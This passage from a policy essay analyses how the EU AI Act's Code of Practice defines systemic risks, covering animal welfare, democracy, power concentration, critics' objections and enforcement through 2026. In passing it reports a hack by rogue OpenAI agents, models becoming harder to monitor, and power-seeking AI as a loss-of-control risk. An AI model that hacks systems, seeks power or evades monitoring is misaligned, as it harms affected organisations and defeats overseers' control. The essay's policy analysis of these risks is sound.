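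For the legal test, the comparison between older and newer models is more useful. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, the oldest of their families in the study, avoided harm about 37% and 36% of the time, compared with 19% and 21% for the newer GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. But the risk doesn't consistently grow with capability, since Claude Opus 4.8, which was also new, avoided harm most often. Every model completed at least 87% of the bookings, so this harm doesn't require frontier capabilities.

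Models' attitudes to animals show no clear trend either. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34% as morally wrong. More capable models were not consistently better or worse. Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 classified 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements as morally wrong, respectively.

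Brazilek and colleagues want a score well below 100% to count as evidence that a model creates a risk to non-human welfare. That is reasonable, but such a score does not show that the risk is systemic. They write that the Code lists "risk to non-human welfare" as a systemic risk, but it is only one of the pooled examples, and the quoted words match the third draft, as reprinted in Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*. Article 13 also requires respect for national customs relating to cultural traditions, so a provider could argue that booking a lawful bullfight harms the bull but does not harm society under EU law.

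### Democratic processes

Targeted persuasion is easy to classify because it falls under harmful manipulation, which every signatory must assess. The Code describes that risk as "strategic distortion", which suggests that a person or model is pursuing an aim. That leaves unintended harms to democracy for the broader search. People may stop believing genuine recordings because fakes are so common. Newspapers may lose the income that pays for reporting when readers turn to AI summaries. Millions of voters may ask the same model about an election and all receive the same selection of facts.

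The evidence on false information shows why such harms are hard to classify. Models "hallucinate", meaning they state false things as if they were true. Hacker and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 did so 40% of the time and GPT-4 29%. Both models are now old, but error rates tend to fall as models improve, which suggests that the risk is not specific to frontier models.

Better models may still do more harm, because they write more convincingly and people check them less. As an invented example, suppose users act without checking on 20% of GPT-3.5's answers and 60% of GPT-4's, and are as likely to do so when the answer is false as when it is true. They would then act on a false answer 8 times in every 100 with the older model and about 17 times with the newer one. Hacker and colleagues accept this kind of argument but think it leaves at best "a narrow road" to treating hallucinations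 as a systemic risk. A provider could test whether a newer model misleads people more often by measuring how often they rely on false answers from each model, as well as each model's error rate.

Uniformity of knowledge depends on how many people use a model and how much competing models differ. Jotautaitė and colleagues found high agreement between models from different companies about animals. Their answers condemned the use of animals for fur in 49% of cases and for meat in 28%, broadly in line with Western norms. Agreement may be lower on politics, but if it is just as high, a voter who consults three chatbots may get much the same view three times. This uniformity would fail the specificity requirement, however, if older models' answers are just as similar to each other.

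Some of the Act's negotiators, representing the co-legislators, considered the legal question already settled. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they told the Commission's vice-president that risks to democracy are systemic risks that providers must assess. The letter is good evidence of what they had intended, but these risks must still meet the conditions in Article 3(65).

Large online platforms face a much simpler test. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34(1)(c) requires them to assess negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Hacker and colleagues point out that the DSA's test does not depend on whether the technology is at the frontier or harms the Union market.

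If an AI summary on a very large search engine gives the wrong date for an election, the error falls under the search engine's DSA assessment. If the same model gives the same wrong date in a small company's app, the DSA assessment does not cover it, and the model's provider must examine it under the AI Act only if the wider risk passes the specificity test.

The AI Act and the DSA overlap when a provider's model is part of a very large platform. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, which Hacker and colleagues quote, the provider is then presumed to have met the Act's corresponding duties unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this works only if the DSA assessment examines the model's risks thoroughly, since a platform's recommendations can spread one wrong answer to millions of people. The platform can see an error spread among its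 users, but the model's provider may see only the original question.

### Concentration of power

The Code mentions risks from "concentration of power" without specifying whose. If an AI system gains power, the case belongs under loss of control, whose description includes "power-seeking behaviour". The remaining cases are those in which people gain power through AI, whether they lead a government, an army or a company.

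The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues placed "power centralization" among the five most severe of the 24 risks. Its estimated probability of catastrophe, like that of environmental harm, stayed above 10% even with countermeasures. The severity scale classed global democratic collapse and "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove, as catastrophic. The scale sets that level at one million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues concede that such a lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

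A dictator has always needed soldiers, tax collectors and censors, and these people can refuse to obey. If AI agents did their work, refusal would no longer limit the dictator's power. If any risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, this one is, because only very capable agents could replace so many people.

The last condition, that the impact can spread "across the value chain", is the problem. Power is most concentrated when very few people have access to the model, and then there may be hardly any value chain. In an extreme case, a company could keep its best model to itself and use it to gain control of a state. The Code's glossary includes the signatory's own use in its definition of "use", so a provider cannot ignore its own conduct. But it could still argue that harm from a model with no customers has no value chain to spread across. The condition is easier to meet if a contractor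 builds the agents into products for several governments.

The difficulties are reversed for economic dominance. If most European firms depended on two or three AI companies, the effect on the market would be clear, and the dependence would extend through the whole value chain. It is doubtful whether the risk is specific to the models' capabilities, because money, chips and a large customer base can make a company dominant even if its model is no better than its rivals'. The case for specificity is stronger if a model can do AI research, an ability the Code lists as a possible source of systemic risk. The leading company could then use each model to build a better one faster than its competitors could follow, and its lead would come from the model's capabilities.

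## Is the category too broad or too weak?

The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities decides most of the cases above, and the Code's critics disagree about it. Civil society groups say it lets providers leave out serious harms. Commentators on the providers' side say that nobody can measure broad social risks by testing a model, so providers should not have to. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, thought the drafters had picked the wrong risks.

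Researchers already applied the term "systemic risk" to a very wide range of harms. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a 2024 literature review by Risto Uuk and colleagues, lists 13 categories, ranging from environmental harm and structural discrimination to loss of control. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, so most of the dispute is about who decides which others to assess.

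### The charge that providers could choose their risks

A week after the third draft appeared in March 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, published *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT objected that a risk outside the fixed list had to pass two tests. The model had to be advanced enough to fall under the rules, and then the provider had to find that the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT thought this would discourage providers from looking for such risks.

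In a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, made a similar complaint to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They wrote that the draft replaced "risk investigation and discovery" with "an optional risk selection process". The wording of the European Commission's text of the third draft supports them, since the code's signatories commit to "selecting and further characterising" systemic risks.

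Both documents are mainly about fundamental rights and the protection of children. Their argument also applies to risks to society as a whole, because the third draft put all these risks on the same optional list. However, CDT went too far in writing that the draft omitted environmental risks altogether, since the draft gave the environment as an example under risks to society as a whole.

The choice of risks matters because later safeguards depend on it. CDT pointed out that outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified. If a provider overlooked correlated errors in bank lending, the outside experts it hired to assess biological weapons and cyberattacks would not have to look for those errors.

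The European consumer organisation BEUC also made the list of systemic risks one of its two main complaints. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), BEUC accepted that the AI Act limited the drafters, but thought it left them ample room to protect consumers better.

### The drafters' reasons

The drafters gave two main reasons for the optional list: systemic risks must arise from high-impact capabilities, and the remaining risks are, in a phrase CDT quotes, "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The drafters had in mind the Act's rules on AI systems (finished products rather than the models inside them), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

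CDT answered by pointing out the limits of each law. A product built on a frontier model may fall outside the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Even if it is covered, its maker must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through product design or technical information, which is little help when the flaw is in the model. Whether the GDPR applies to a model depends on a case-by-case assessment. The Digital Markets Act binds only companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and it does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Digital Services Act, as explained above, requires risk assessments only from the largest platforms and search engines.

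The "other laws" argument works better for some risks to society as a whole than for others. Banks have their own supervisors, and the Digital Markets Act deals with at least some forms of market power. But none of the four laws would require anyone to assess whether AI agents neglect farm animals or help a government to rule without officials. The argument also has a legal weakness, because Article 55 makes no general exception for risks that other laws cover. Recital 118 creates only a limited presumption for models built into very large platforms, and lawmakers would have had little need for that presumption if they had wanted a general exception.

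The disagreement about high-impact capabilities is harder to settle. The joint letter's signatories relied on the Act's negotiators, who had written to Virkkunen in March 2025 that the risks of a designated model are inherently significant and need no further narrowing. Article 51 partly supports this view, because a model can enter the strictest class through its *impact* alone, without having high-impact capabilities. On the drafters' reading, such a model might have no systemic risks to assess, since no risk can be specific to capabilities the model lacks.

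Despite this gap, the wording of Article 3(65) still favours the drafters' reading. The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" describes the risk, not the model, and it would be redundant if every serious risk from a designated model counted as systemic.

CDT also disputed the facts, citing research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against it. If frontier models follow the same pattern, this kind of discrimination gets worse as capabilities improve, which would support calling it systemic but wouldn't settle the question.

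### How far the final Code answered the objection

The final Code replaces "selecting" with "identifying" and requires a structured process. A signatory can no longer treat the search itself as optional.

But the signatory itself decides which risks are systemic, and it can reject one for lack of specificity. Even independent evaluators test only for risks the signatory has identified. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter asked the Commission to issue enforcement priorities confirming that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities" (closing statement, reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*).

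The final text therefore met about half of the objection. The simplest way to meet more of it would be to require a short written reason for every risk that a provider lists and then rejects. This would add little work for the provider, which has to analyse those risks anyway. The AI Office could then notice a bad decision without first asking for the records.

### Everyday failures and rare catastrophes

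Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) responds to the first draft of the Code, which had six fixed risks. It objects that three of the six depend mainly on malicious users, that chemical and biological threats remain remote, and that loss of control is "a speculative notion" without a clear definition. It adds that automating AI research is not a risk in itself.

Hugging Face thought the main danger was unintentional harm, as companies put immature AI into products on an unprecedented scale. It gave the example of faulty AI-written code causing an outage like the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a defective security update crashed computers around the world. Another example was a model that summarises people's histories to help decide who receives unemployment benefits. Hugging Face feared that the drafters' list would draw money and researchers away from such problems. It also suspected that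 the list was attractive because the largest developers already worked on those risks, which would leave smaller companies to meet requirements for which little shared evidence existed.

Later events have weakened the part about loss of control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports Virkkunen's warning that incidents such as the hack of Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents are likely to recur.

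Rogue agents are dangerous, but Hugging Face is right that everyday failures can still get too little attention. A provider has a limited number of people who can assess risks, and if they all work on the four specified risks, nobody is left to examine what happens when thousands of public offices rely on the same faulty summaries.

Hugging Face treated systems as having "high-impact capabilities" if companies *marketed* them as able to write secure code or assess benefit claims, which doesn't fit the Act's definition, because the Act measures a model against the most advanced ones. A mediocre model can summarise a benefit claim badly, perhaps more often than a good one, and the CrowdStrike outage happened without a frontier model. Older technology can also cause many of the harms with a long record, so the risks with the best evidence are often the hardest to fit into the definition. This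 is more a reason to amend the Act than to rewrite the Code.

Hugging Face's proposed remedy is more useful for society as a whole than its reading of the law. The company wanted independent researchers to study the risks, perhaps under the direction of the AI Office's scientific panel, with developers supplying information. A provider can test whether copies of its own model make the same mistakes about borrowers, but only someone with access to several companies' models can find out whether those models share mistakes.

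### Risks that a provider cannot measure

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that the third draft covered too much. It asks for a list limited to risks that are "specific, clear, and assessable at model level", so that providers do not spend finite resources on work of doubtful value. It would therefore move even harmful manipulation to the optional list. It argues that whether a model manipulates people depends heavily on the product around the model, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans certain manipulative techniques.

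Hugging Face, which otherwise wanted quite different things from the Code, also thought persuasion depends too much on context to be evaluated in a model alone. If they are right about manipulation, which researchers can at least study in experiments, the argument applies even more strongly to the concentration of power. A provider can test whether its model could do a tax inspector's job, but not whether a government will dismiss its tax inspectors.

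The second draft of the Code included a criterion that providers be able to assess the risk, but the third draft dropped it. If it had stayed, a provider could have rejected many risks to society as a whole without considering whether they were specific to frontier capabilities. The final Code does not list this condition among the essential characteristics of systemic risk, so a risk can be systemic even if it is very hard to measure.

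There are good reasons for leaving the criterion out. Difficulty in measuring a risk makes estimates less certain without making the harm less likely. Assessment under the Code also extends beyond laboratory tests. According to one of its recitals, as reproduced by Zacherl, signatories should take account of the software into which others may build the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. And a provider can reduce some risks that it cannot measure well, because it decides who gets access to the model, what its terms forbid and how quickly it releases an update to everyone.

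The objection about the burden on providers is stronger. Once a provider accepts that a risk is systemic, it must meet the Code's requirements for model evaluations. Evaluators need relevant expertise, and the Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate or three years' work in the field. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent evaluators with "significant domain expertise" must also test the model unless it is similar to one already found safe. Qualified evaluators exist for cyberattacks, but it is less obvious who has three years' experience of measuring how a language model affects the balance of power in a state.

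If a provider searches early and finds no qualified outside evaluators, the Code lets it go ahead without them, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A provider that keeps a vague social risk on its list still takes on work and uncertainty that a competitor can avoid by rejecting the same risk. This incentive probably does more to keep such risks out of assessments than the Code's wording does. The Code's principle of proportionality offers a partial solution, because it allows less scrutiny and shorter documentation for smaller risks. The AI Office could encourage providers to keep doubtful social risks on their lists by accepting modest assessments of them.

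### What companies assess in practice

Before the Code existed, companies' safety frameworks focused on a few dangerous capabilities. The joint letter quotes the drafters as wanting to make compliance "as easy as possible" with a type of framework that many companies already used. Its signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited set out to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. They added that Meta and Google left bias and discrimination out of theirs.

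The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a company can arrive at a short list. OpenAI prioritized risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. The three it tracked were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. "Net new" resembles the Act's specificity requirement, and "measurable" is close to what the industry paper recommended. A slow loss of trust in news would be unlikely to meet these criteria, because it is hard to measure and not instantaneous. But OpenAI wrote them before the final Code, and the Code does not let a signatory reject a systemic risk because it develops slowly.

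*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. A general account like this cannot establish how a company treats social risks, and neither can the company's Framework alone. The Code requires a Framework to describe the process for assessing risks and the criteria for accepting them, while the risks a provider identifies for a particular model belong in its Model Report.

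That report goes to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information in it. Signatories commit to publishing summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "as necessary". So if a published summary names only the four specified risks, outsiders cannot conclude that the provider found no others, or tell how long it spent considering the concentration of power.

The AI Office discusses such practices with signatories in a taskforce. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the taskforce's third meeting covered harmful manipulation and forecasting when models might reach more dangerous capabilities. The Code requires these forecasts only for risks with defined tiers. A provider may use other criteria for a social risk, in which case it need not forecast when that risk will become worse.

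The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, is more relevant to social risks. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office presented ways to use data on how people use a model after release. Such data could partly answer the complaint about measurement, because a provider that can't predict how many newspapers or ministries will come to depend on its model can still track the number as it grows. The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a provider may go further with a model because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The clauses are especially tempting for risks to society as a whole, since almost any company can argue that its rivals would cause the same harm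 anyway.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

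In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission had asked companies how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Virkkunen did not mention risks to society as a whole, although the questions on evaluators and monitoring could bring up information about them. If a company still fails to comply after further steps, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual turnover.

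Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, how they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are mostly about loss of control and cyber offence, which is understandable after a year of serious incidents.

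Some of the Code's critics have changed their emphasis too. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both signed the joint letter of 2025, have since helped write an open letter to EU leaders. The letter cites cyberattack capabilities and loss-of-control incidents as evidence that systemic risk has risen sharply. It also warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. This reliance on providers is an even greater problem for other systemic risks, because with a specified risk the AI Office at least knows what to look for.

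The European Commission has begun to publish detailed guidance on the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risks and gives providers a checklist. Similar guidance on other systemic risks would be most useful if it explained how to apply the specificity requirement, with worked examples of risks that meet it and risks that don't.

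For now, the European Commission says in its published answers about the Code that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. That gives a provider little reason to do more about social risks than the Code clearly demands. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so a review is due by about July 2027. By then, the Office should have enough Model Reports to count how often providers have identified a systemic risk beyond the four that the Code names.
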